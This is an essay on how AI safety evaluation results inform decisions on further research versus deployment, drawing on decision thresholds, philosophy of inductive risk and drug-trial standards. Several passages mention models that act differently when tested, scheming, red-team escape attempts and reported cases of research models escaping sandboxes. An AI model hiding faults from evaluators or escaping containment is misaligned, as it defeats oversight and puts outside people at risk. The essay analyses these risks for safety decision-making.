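# How safety evaluation results should be used to decide between further research and deployment

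## Evaluations and the decisions they inform

A safety evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Developers run these tests on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, and use the results to decide what to study next and whether to deploy a model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. The same result often provides much of the evidence needed for the research decision but little of the evidence needed for the deployment decision.

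Suppose a developer gives a model 500 harmful requests, all of which it should refuse, and it answers 2. A researcher can act on this the same afternoon. She reads the two transcripts, looks for what they have in common, writes fifty variations and checks which of those the model also answers. The number of failures hardly matters to her, since even one would give her a lead. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a real weakness of this sort, in which one system consistently gave bomb-building instructions when the request was in Morse code. Researchers discovered it only after the system's release.

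Someone deciding on release learns much less from the 2 failures. The failure rate in the test is 0.4%, but the 500 requests are not a random sample of the harmful requests the model will receive in use. Even if they were, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.05% to about 1.4%, which means 50 to 1,400 harmful answers a day for a service that receives 100,000 such requests daily. Testers write hard requests on purpose, which pushes the measured rate above the everyday one, while people who want a harmful answer keep rephrasing until something works, which has the opposite effect. The count also leaves out how bad the two answers were, so two rude replies would give the same rate as two workable recipes for a pathogen. The decision also depends partly on facts outside the test, such as who will have access and whether a separate filter would have caught the answers.

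### Kinds of evaluation

*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, sorts evaluations by what they measure: capability, behaviour (which it calls "propensity") or the strength of safeguards ("control").

A capability test measures what a model can do when the tester tries to elicit its best performance. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, compares a model's answers to virology questions with those of human experts. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the experts scored 22% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7%, plus or minus 8.3 points. Code World Model, the language model under assessment, scored about the same as the experts. A high score shows that a model has knowledge someone could misuse, but not that it would provide that knowledge or that a person could use it to make a weapon.

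Behaviour tests examine what a model does when it has several options. The same report includes one on honesty, which checks for outputs that contradict what the model learned in training. Such tests are easy to misread. A truthful answer requires both knowledge and honesty, as Grey and Segerie point out, so a model that becomes more truthful may only have learned more facts. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. This problem is worst in tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims the model's developers did not intend, because a scheming model would have reason to behave well when observed.

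Safeguard tests try to defeat the protections around a model, often through red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes continuous red-teaming in which teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet from inside a closed research system, or to contact other AI agents they are meant to be isolated from. If the models fail, the barrier may be strong, or the models may be too weak to beat it. Grey and Segerie treat this difference as important for deployment, since a barrier that held only because the attacker was weak may fail against the next model.

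All three kinds of test can prove that a dangerous ability is present, because one success is enough, but none can prove that it is absent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concluded in 2025 that current tests could not rule out any given harmful capability or behaviour. This limit matters more for deployment than for further research, because research can build on what a test finds, while clearance for deployment relies on what a test fails to find, which is weaker evidence.

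Research can also make a test less informative. If the developer retrains the model on the 2 failures and then repeats the same 500 requests, zero failures may mean only that the model has learned those requests. The developer then needs a held-out test, which is kept out of development so that its result remains independent evidence.

### From contained research to general release

A frontier model usually passes through several steps before public release. OpenAI names three (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. External deployment can mean giving access to a few people outside the developer or to everyone, and it helps to treat the two separately.

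In contained research, the developer trains or tests a system while restricting its access to the outside world. OpenAI uses sandboxes that limit what a model can access, virtual machines that separate it from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet. While these safeguards work, people outside the company face little risk, and the developer can reverse the decision to proceed by stopping the run. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

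Containment barriers sometimes fail. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox in July 2026. The escape became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the outside company it affected. In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Stopping a run ends the danger from that run but does not repair damage already done elsewhere.

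Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff use the model for practical work. ITHome notes that OpenAI employees can then give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. The company and its staff bear the most direct risk, though not all of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal choices shape the systems the public later receives, and that public scrutiny cannot correct faults nobody outside the company can see. A developer can easily withdraw the model from its staff, but that does not remove the code the model has written or undo its contribution to a successor. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that far less is publicly known about internal deployment decisions than about external releases.

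In a limited external deployment, the developer gives access to a chosen group of customers or testers. They bear the risk, along with anyone their use of the model affects. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can watch for misuse, add a filter or end access.

General release extends the risk to people who never chose to use the model, such as the targets of a fraud or a cyberattack. The developer can still withdraw a model that it hosts, though not the answers people have already saved. It can no longer withdraw the model once it publishes the weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that anyone who has downloaded the weights can copy the model, modify it and run it where the developer can't monitor it. Theft of the weights has much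 the same effect, so even a model kept in contained research can become impossible to withdraw without any decision to release it.

Evaluation before publication therefore has to cover what the model could do after other people modify it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tests of worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, because the safeguards in published models are relatively easy to remove. OpenAI ran such a test on its gpt-oss models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the company reported that versions retrained for harm did not reach its high capability thresholds. A 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues nevertheless concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological risks, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Both findings can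 be true, because a model can stay below a developer's threshold and still make some harm a little easier.

### Errors, thresholds and safety cases

At every step the developer can make two kinds of error. It can judge an unsafe system safe enough (a false clearance) or hold back a system that is safe enough (a false alarm). *Safety cases for frontier AI* uses "safe enough" for a system that does not pose unacceptable risk. Such a system may still pose some risk.

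False clearances tend to be discovered when they lead to incidents. False alarms mostly stay hidden because nobody sees how the system would have behaved in use, but a developer can measure the resulting delays and the resources spent on extra safeguards. Tightening security in OpenAI's research environments in 2026 caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. This evidence does not show whether the precautions were excessive.

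A step should not be taken if the probability that it is unsafe exceeds the decision threshold, which depends on how bad a false clearance would be compared with a false alarm. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be, such as a cap on the yearly chance of an accident that kills many people. In 2023, UK Government guidance advised developers to set such limits in advance and to be ready to pause development or deployment if the promised safeguards were not in place.

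Abilities are easier to test than risks, which also depend on who uses a model and what protections surround it. Many developers therefore use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's "High" thresholds is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the more dangerous "Critical" level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

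METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six did both. Naver, Amazon and xAI set conditions for deployment alone, Magic and NVIDIA for development alone, and Cohere for neither.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the term to deployment in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) later extended it to training. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful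 actions. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

### Two meanings of "further research"

Training can need its own safety argument because "further research" includes running experiments that may be dangerous, as well as choosing what to investigate. A weak hint is enough reason to investigate something, because if the 2 failures in 500 turn out to be flukes, the researcher who followed them up has lost only a few days. But training a more capable model, or retraining one for harm to see how bad the result is, can injure people who had no say in it if containment fails. A hint that such an experiment would be interesting isn't enough to justify running it, because it doesn't show that the experiment is safe.

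After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research workloads in which frontier models could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet, then assessed each one before letting it resume, Help Net Security reported. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs and evaluations to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Smaller experiments can provide evidence for deciding whether to run larger ones, although they also need some assurance of safety before they start.

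Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a similar division later in the year. It postponed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks but let smaller-scale internal research continue, according to UA.News's *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a risk assessment before each new training run and before internal use, as well as before commercial release.

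Some experiments are dangerous because of what they might discover. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* relays a report, unconfirmed by OpenAI, that the company's chief research officer told staff to stop giving its models certain cryptography problems. Anyone who learned a method for breaking widely used encryption could do harm with it, however well the company had contained the model that found it. Safety research can carry the same risk. Techniques for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system help evaluators find its limits, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that they could be sensitive to share.

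## How the cost of error sets the evidence needed

Anyone who clears a system for use accepts some chance of being wrong, and how much is tolerable depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers of science developed this idea in the 1950s while debating whether scientists have to make ethical judgments when they weigh evidence. Doctors later used a similar idea to create a method for deciding when to test and when to treat.

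### Accepting a hypothesis

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the strength of evidence needed to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be in ethical terms. He reasoned that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work, but no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. In his examples, we would want a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but would settle for less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

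Rudner's opponents already agreed that values help scientists choose their problems, but they thought that choice came before the science started. Rudner argued that values also enter the scientific method itself, when a scientist picks a significance level or decides that a probability is high enough to accept a hypothesis. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had asked them in those terms. Although the first bomb test was an experiment, that did not reduce the evidence it needed, because a mistake of that kind would have killed people far from the test site.

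Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, but should assign probabilities and let other people decide what to do. In his main example, a doctor wants to give children polio vaccine from a batch that might contain live virus, and a vet wants to give the same vaccine to pet monkeys. The same probability that the batch is clean could be high enough for the monkeys and too low for the children, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the batch will give the wrong answer for one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't solve the problem, because it would be too strict for every less dangerous use.

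Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his own view. He also admitted that his proposal needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable, and that it did not resemble ordinary science, where textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a probability.

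Even if Jeffrey's argument has problems as an account of science, it applies well to a safety evaluation that has to inform two decisions. A research team and a release committee can use the same probability, but a single verdict of "safe" would not suit both of them, just as it would not suit both the doctor and the vet.

### Choosing what to measure

Evaluators make many choices before they have a probability to report. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argued that such choices also carry inductive risk, the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. A scientist can choose an unreliable method, misclassify the data or interpret them using a false assumption. Douglas held that if she can foresee that such an error would hurt people, she should weigh that harm when choosing.

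Douglas drew her evidence from studies of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which rats received dioxin for two years. Three sets of pathologists eventually examined the same slides of the female rats' livers, and the published version of Douglas's article gives their counts for the 50 rats that received 10 nanograms per kilogram of body weight each day. The original study reported 20 with liver tumours. Robert Squire, who re-examined the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, found 27. Seven pathologists who examined them again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry found 9, using majority votes because they could not agree.

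All three counts were significantly higher than the corresponding count for undosed rats, so dioxin appeared harmful at that dose whichever count was used. How harmful it appeared depended on the count, and Maine relaxed its regulation after the 1990 reading. A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, which tends to make regulation too weak and harm the public, while treating every borderline growth as cancer tends to make regulation too strict and harm industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally reduce this problem, but it couldn't do so fully here because the two higher doses had visibly damaged the livers.

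The choice of interpretation mattered even more. Rats on the lowest dose, 1 nanogram, did not have significantly more tumours than undosed rats. Some scientists took this as evidence of a safe dose, while others pointed out that a group of 50 rats was too small to reveal a 1% increase in cancer. Douglas reports that countries that assumed a safe dose existed allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that assumed no dose was safe, such as the United States.

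An AI evaluator faces the same kinds of choice. Suppose she finds 6 borderline answers in addition to the 2 harmful ones among 500. Counting the borderline answers would raise the failure rate from 0.4% to 1.6%. Jeffrey's advice still works here, because she can report both figures and let the release committee choose. It works less well when she must choose what to measure. If her budget covers a test for help with biological weapons or a test for help with cyberattacks, but not both, she will have no figure to report for the test she skips, and the committee cannot infer one from the other test's result.

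People who want to keep value judgments out of risk assessment would reply that evaluators should aim only at accuracy and leave the consequences of error to a separate decision analysis. That division can work if the decision-makers help plan the tests by saying which missed danger would be worst and how much effort it deserves. They then make the value judgment instead of the evaluators, but they still have to make it before testing begins. Douglas's position does not excuse wishful thinking, since she agreed with Hempel that wanting a hypothesis to be true is no reason to believe it.

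Evaluators may also have to give a simpler answer than a probability. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by considering the form in which they have to communicate results. AI evaluators face this situation when company policy depends on whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Someone has to place a borderline model on one side or the other, and the consequences of misplacing it are a reason to favor one side.

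### Pursuit and acceptance

Scientists spend much of their time on ideas that nobody has yet accepted. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means working on it. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) explains that someone pursuing an idea may state it more precisely, apply it to new cases and test its consequences without believing it. *Theory Pursuit* (Whitt, 2023) gives the example of the many nineteenth-century chemists who used Dalton's atomic theory in their research but were reluctant or unwilling to accept it.

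According to *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990), Laudan also proposed that scientists may rationally pursue a research tradition that is making faster progress in solving problems than any of its rivals. Von Eckardt criticises this test, and it would be hard to apply to a newly discovered fault in an AI model, which has no record of progress to compare.

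Duerr and Fischer instead judge whether a project is worth pursuing by weighing its expected gain in knowledge against its cost, an approach they take from the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Peirce. The expected gain depends on the value of the possible results and the chance of obtaining them. Some experiments are worthwhile whatever the result. For example, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out.

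On this approach, an unlikely hypothesis can deserve a lot of work. Jeffrey gave a playful example in which knowledge was worth 1,000 units and a failed inquiry wasted only a little effort, so inquiry was rational even if the chance of success was as low as 0.001. When choosing what to pursue, researchers can also rely on analogies and rules of thumb that would be poor grounds for accepting a theory. But Duerr and Fischer reject the idea that the standard for pursuit is simply a weaker version of the standard for acceptance, because an idea worth pursuing also has to promise something, and a well-supported hypothesis may be too uninteresting to justify more work.

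An evaluator can therefore investigate whether a model hides its abilities without believing that it does. To approve a release, a committee has to go further and treat the model as safe enough. Peirce was weighing time, energy and money, so a decision to run a dangerous experiment must also take into account possible harm to other people.

### The decision threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a system is unsafe. Proceeding brings a benefit *B* if the system is safe and a loss *L* if it is unsafe, while not proceeding brings neither. The expected value of proceeding is the benefit multiplied by the chance of receiving it, minus the loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it:

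(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

Proceeding is better than stopping when this is greater than zero, which means that *B* must be greater than *p*(*B* + *L*). Dividing both sides by *B* + *L* gives the decision threshold:

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*)

*L* is the loss from a false clearance, and *B* is the benefit lost through a false alarm. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B*, so doubling both does not change it.

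Suppose that releasing a safe system does 1 unit of good and releasing an unsafe one does 99 units of harm. The numbers in this example are invented. Release is then justified only if the probability that the system is unsafe is below 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. A committee using this threshold should refuse to release a system that is 98% likely to be safe, because the expected benefit is 0.98 units and the expected harm is 1.98.

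Suppose that contained research on the same system offers the same benefit, but causes the same loss only if the system is unsafe and the containment fails. If *c* is the chance that containment fails, the expected loss from an unsafe system falls from *L* to *cL*, and the threshold becomes *B*/(*B* + *cL*). With a 4% chance of failure, *cL* is 3.96 and the threshold is 1/4.96, or about 20%.

A system with a 5% probability of being unsafe falls between the two thresholds. Studying it under containment has an expected value of about 0.75, while releasing it has an expected value of −4, so the evidence is strong enough to justify the research but not the release.

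The gap depends on the containment:

| Chance that containment fails | Threshold for contained research |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 4% | 20% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

As containment weakens, the research threshold falls towards the release threshold, and it reaches it when containment is certain to fail. For the system with a 5% probability of being unsafe, research stops being worthwhile once the chance that containment fails exceeds about 19%. A developer therefore needs evidence about its containment as well as its model, especially now that models have escaped from containment in practice.

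Containment lowers the evidence needed for an experiment only if the experiment is worth doing. The 20% threshold for research assumes that the research is worth as much as release. If it were worth only a tenth as much, the threshold would drop to about 2.5%, and the 5% system would be too dangerous to study even behind the same barriers. But an experiment may teach researchers just as much if the system proves to be unsafe, since finding the fault may be its purpose. If the benefit arrives either way, the threshold rises to about 25%.

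The thresholds also determine how strong a favourable result must be. To lower the probability that a system is unsafe from 5% to 1%, a test result must be about 5.2 times as likely to come from a safe system as from an unsafe one. If it were only twice as likely, the probability would fall to 2.6%, still too high for release. The contained research needs no favourable result, because 5% is already below its threshold.

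### Whether to test first

If a committee cannot yet release a system, it can abandon it or test it further. Doctors face a similar choice when they suspect a disease. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for that choice in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. If the probability of disease is below the lower, "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing. If it is above the higher, "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and let the result decide. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

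A test is useful for treatment only if some result would change what the doctor does. Suppose a patient's probability of heart disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who would treat the patient either way gains nothing from the test and should not make the patient take it.

For the release of an AI system the order is reversed, because the probability in question is that the system is unsafe. A low probability favours release and a high one favours holding the system back. Suppose a further test costs 0.1 units, catches 90% of unsafe systems and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 systems with a 5% probability of being unsafe, 500 would be unsafe, and 50 of those would pass the test, along with 9,025 of the 9,500 safe systems. A system that passes therefore has a 50 in 9,075 chance of being unsafe, or about 0.55%, which is below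 the release threshold of 1%.

The expected value of testing and then releasing only if the system passes is:

0.9025 × 1 − 0.005 × 99 − 0.1 ≈ 0.31

The first term is the benefit from safe systems that pass, the second is the loss from unsafe systems that pass, and the third is the loss from running the test. Abandoning the system is worth 0 and releasing it at once is worth −4, so the committee should test first. A flag would raise the probability that the system is unsafe to about 49%. The committee should still hold back every flagged system, even though about half would be safe, when a false clearance does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm.

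With these numbers, testing is the best of the three choices when the probability that the system is unsafe is between about 0.17% and 7.8%. Below that range, the committee should release without another test, because the test would reduce the danger too little to justify running it. Above that range, the chance that an unsafe system would pass is too high to justify the test.

A pass leaves the 5% system at 0.55%, which is still inside the range, so a second test would be worth running on the same terms even though the system may already be released. A second pass would lower the probability to about 0.06%, and further testing would no longer be worthwhile. This calculation assumes that the two tests make mistakes independently. If both tests miss the same systems, the second pass adds no evidence. Drug developers also gather evidence in stages, through trials that expose more people as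 confidence grows.

Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the two-threshold method recommends too little testing because it treats a test's error rates as fixed. Many tests produce a score and leave the doctor to choose the cut-off, and the best cut-off changes with the probability of disease. The same thing can happen in the AI example, where the test above is not worth running on a system with a 10% probability of being unsafe. If the evaluators can set a stricter pass mark that catches 98% of unsafe systems and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, testing that system has an expected value of about 0.42 and becomes worthwhile. At a 5% probability, the stricter mark raises the value of testing from 0.31 to 0.56.

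### When a weak result is enough

A test result too weak to affect a release decision is still strong enough to guide research if it changes which experiment is worth running.

Suppose a team has a week to look for one of two weaknesses in a model. It estimates a 10% chance that the model can be tricked by coded requests and a 12% chance that it can be tricked by role-play. If both searches would take the same resources and be equally informative, the team should study role-play. Then the model gives a strange answer to a coded request in a quick test, and such an answer is twice as likely if the weakness is real as if it isn't. The chance of that weakness rises to about 18%, so the team should switch to studying coded requests, even though the weakness probably doesn't exist.

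A mistake would cost the team only the difference between two ways of spending the week, and the next experiment would often correct it.

Some weak results aren't useful, even for research. If the strange answer had raised the chance of the first weakness only from 10% to 11%, the team would still have studied role-play. And if the team had already decided to test both, even a stronger result wouldn't have changed its plan.

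### Limits of the model

The formula needs a value for *p*, and often nobody can justify one. Jeffrey noted that the most influential school of statistics in his day denied that there were reasonable grounds for assigning probabilities to many sets of hypotheses. Sometimes a range is enough. If evaluators can agree only that a system's probability of being unsafe lies between 2% and 15%, then at both ends of the range the contained research in the example is still justified and immediate release is not. The range doesn't settle whether to run the further test, because with the original pass mark, testing is justified only up to 7.8%.

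The statistician Abraham Wald proposed that, when no probability is available, one should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, holding a system back loses at most the benefit of 1. Following the original test's result has an expected loss of 10 if the system is unsafe, mostly because the test would pass one unsafe system in ten. Wald's rule therefore means holding back every system, including those that passed. Jeffrey considered this too cautious as a general policy, but he thought extreme caution was sometimes right and said that nobody had explained when.

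The error rates of the test may be just as uncertain. In the example, the original test has to catch at least 84% of unsafe systems to be worth running on the 5% system. If unsafe models recognised the test and behaved well, so that it caught only half of them, releasing every system that passed would have an expected value of about −1.7, which is worse than abandoning them all. Evaluators can measure how often a test catches faults they have planted, but may not know how well that rate predicts the test's performance on a model that is hiding a fault. Failures that are rare in ordinary use can also require a very large number of trials.

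People may disagree even more about the loss. If the loss from releasing an unsafe system were 9 units instead of 99, the release threshold would be 10% and the committee could release the 5% system immediately. At 999 units, the release threshold would be 0.1%. The threshold for contained research with a 4% chance of failure would then be about 2.4%, so the 5% system would be too dangerous even to study. An excellent estimate of *p* can therefore leave the decision as disputed as before if people disagree about *L*.

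The formula compares proceeding with never proceeding, but a committee can usually wait. Suppose a month's delay would lose a tenth of the benefit and settle whether the system was safe. If it was safe, releasing it today would gain only 0.1 units over waiting, so the threshold for immediate release would fall from 1% to about 0.1%. Waiting is most valuable when the release cannot be undone, as with published weights. If the developer could withdraw the system at the first sign of trouble, early release would risk a smaller loss.

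Deciding by expected value is also easier to defend when losses can average out over many decisions. If a company released 100 systems, each with an independent 1% probability of being unsafe, it would have a 63% chance of releasing at least one unsafe system. The company might survive this if it lost only money. If a single failure could kill a large number of people, the gains from the other releases would not make up for the deaths, and a limit on the total risk across releases would make more sense than a separate threshold for each one.

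The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. A patient who takes a medicine usually receives the benefit and bears most of the risk, and can refuse. The benefit from releasing an AI system goes largely to its developer and customers, while the victim of a cyberattack carried out with the system may never have used it. If the developer would bear only 9 of the 99 units of loss, its own interests would give a threshold of 10%, ten times the threshold for everyone together. Counting everyone's losses brings the threshold back to 1%, but the people at risk may still object that they were never asked to accept it.

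## Drug trials and their different standards for testing and for sale

A new drug passes through at least four decisions: whether people may take it for the first time, whether to run a large trial, whether a company may sell it, and whether it should stay on sale. In the United States, the company decides whether a large trial is worth paying for, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the final decision on the other three.

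| Decision | Question | Main evidence | Tolerated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human use | Is a small dose unlikely to cause serious harm? | Laboratory and animal tests | No fixed rate; a low dose and slow pace limit the harm |
| Large trial | Is the drug active enough to deserve more study? | Small trials, often without a control group | In a common cancer design, up to 5% of inactive drugs pass and up to 20% of active ones fail |
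| Approval for sale | Does the drug work, and do its benefits outweigh its risks? | Controlled trials and a larger safety record | Usually a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug passes a given trial; no fixed rate for safety |
| Continued sale | Do the benefits and risks look the same in wider use? | Further trials and reports of side effects | No fixed rate; the FDA can change the label or withdraw approval |

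### First human use

Before first testing a drug in people, a company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin if the FDA does not object within 30 days. In this early stage, called phase I, researchers look for a dose that people can tolerate. The company does not have to show yet that the drug works, even though volunteers can be badly hurt.

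In March 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London received an antibody called TGN1412. The German company TeGenero had designed it to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease by stimulating immune cells. Within about 90 minutes the men began to have a violent immune reaction, and then their organs started to fail. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam et al., 2006) reported that all six survived after intensive care.

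The men had received one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, but the monkeys were a poor guide to this drug. British researchers later found that some human memory cells in the immune system carry the receptor that TGN1412 stimulates, while the same cells in those monkeys do not. The schedule made matters worse because staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart, which gave them no time to see how the first man reacted before they treated the next.

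An expert group under the immunologist Gordon Duff, appointed by the UK government, recommended that researchers start such trials with one person at a time and base the first dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in humans, not only on what animals can tolerate. The antibody eventually returned to human trials. Tabares and colleagues (2014) started healthy volunteers on a thousandth of the London dose, went up to about 7% of it, and saw no such reaction.

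The London trial needed better evidence about the risks to its participants, rather than about whether TGN1412 worked. It also needed a plan to limit the harm if that evidence was wrong. Giving a low dose to one person at a time reduces the loss if the drug proves dangerous, much as containment does in the threshold formula. Regulators are still working on how to choose the dose. The FDA issued draft guidance on first-in-human doses in June 2026, according to AABB's *FDA Releases Three Draft Guidances on Drug and Biologic Development* (2026).

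### The choice to run a large trial

Researchers use phase II trials to decide whether a drug works well enough to justify a large trial. For cancer drugs, they have usually counted the patients whose tumours shrink by at least half. *Optimal Two-Stage Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials* (Simon, 1989) shows how to make this decision while giving a drug that has little effect to as few patients as possible.

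Researchers using his method choose one response rate that is too low to be interesting and another that would make the drug worth pursuing. In one of his designs these are 10% and 30%, and the trial runs as follows:

1. Treat 10 patients. If at most 1 responds, stop and reject the drug.
2. Otherwise, treat 19 more. If at most 5 of the 29 respond, reject the drug. If 6 or more respond, study it further.

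For a drug with a true response rate of 10%, the chance that at most 1 of the first 10 patients responds is:

0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.74

The trial therefore stops early 74% of the time and treats 15 patients on average. Such a drug has a 4.7% chance of passing both stages, just under the 5% limit that Simon set for this design. A drug with a response rate of 30% has an 80.5% chance of passing. Researchers would reject about one in five drugs of that quality, usually after ten patients.

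Researchers could miss fewer good drugs by treating more people. Simon's design that limits the chance of missing a good drug to 10%, with the same 5% limit on the chance of accepting an inactive one, treats an average of 22.5 patients when the drug is poor, instead of 15. His designs let researchers stop early for failure but not for success. He considered it unethical to keep giving patients a drug that does little, whereas a promising drug gives researchers reason to treat more people and learn how long the responses last.

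A 4.7% chance of passing an inactive drug is less than double the 2.5% usual in a trial for approval. Trials that decide on further testing differ more from approval trials in what they measure and how well they measure it.

Simon's trial has no control group, so its error rate depends on the assumption that an uninteresting drug would shrink tumours in 10% of these patients. If the hospital happened to recruit people with unusually responsive cancers, and the same drug shrank tumours in 20% of them, its chance of passing would rise from 4.7% to about 43%. The trial also measures tumour shrinkage rather than survival, and a drug can shrink a tumour without helping the patient live longer. 29 patients are also too few to reveal many side effects. If a drug caused a fatal reaction in 1 patient in 100, there would be a 75% chance that none of the 29 had it.

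Even the response rate remains uncertain. A drug that barely passes has helped 6 of 29 patients (21%), with an ordinary 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 40%. Simon therefore wrote that such trials "do not determine the 'effectiveness' of the treatment", only whether it deserves more work.

The share of poor drugs among those tested matters too. Suppose researchers test 1,000 drugs with this design, and 100 have a response rate of 30% while the other 900 have a rate of 10%. About 81 of the better drugs and 42 of the poor ones would pass, so about a third of the drugs that passed would be poor. That would be a bad result if the drugs were then sold, but it is reasonable for choosing what to study next, because it narrows 1,000 candidates to about 123 and the next trial can find most of the mistakes.

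Real drugs often fail after passing. The industry group BIO and two data companies, in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), calculated the share of drug programmes that moved on from each phase:

| Step | Share that moved on | Left from 100 starting phase I |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I to phase II | 52.0% | 52 |
| Phase II to phase III | 28.9% | 15 |
| Phase III to application for approval | 57.8% | 9 |
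| Application to approval | 90.6% | 8 |

Phase II removed the most candidates. About 42% of the drugs that went on to a large trial still never reached an application for approval, even though their developers had thought the earlier results good enough to justify heavy spending. Companies drop some drugs for commercial reasons, so these figures overstate how often drugs failed for scientific reasons.

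### Substantial evidence for approval

US law has required drugs to be effective as well as safe since 1962. A company must supply "substantial evidence", meaning adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The FDA explains to companies how to meet this standard in *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide that revises the FDA's 2019 draft of the same name.

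Researchers typically assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo, hide who received which, and specify the main analysis in advance. They can then separate the drug's effect from natural recovery, patients' expectations and biased observation. The effect must also matter to patients. A very large trial can detect a benefit too small to be worth having, and the FDA does not accept statistical significance alone.

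A drug can be effective without being safe, so the FDA must separately find that its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA may want a larger and more certain benefit from a riskier drug. Some trials are big enough to show that a drug works but too small or too short to show that it is safe, so the company may have to run a longer or additional trial.

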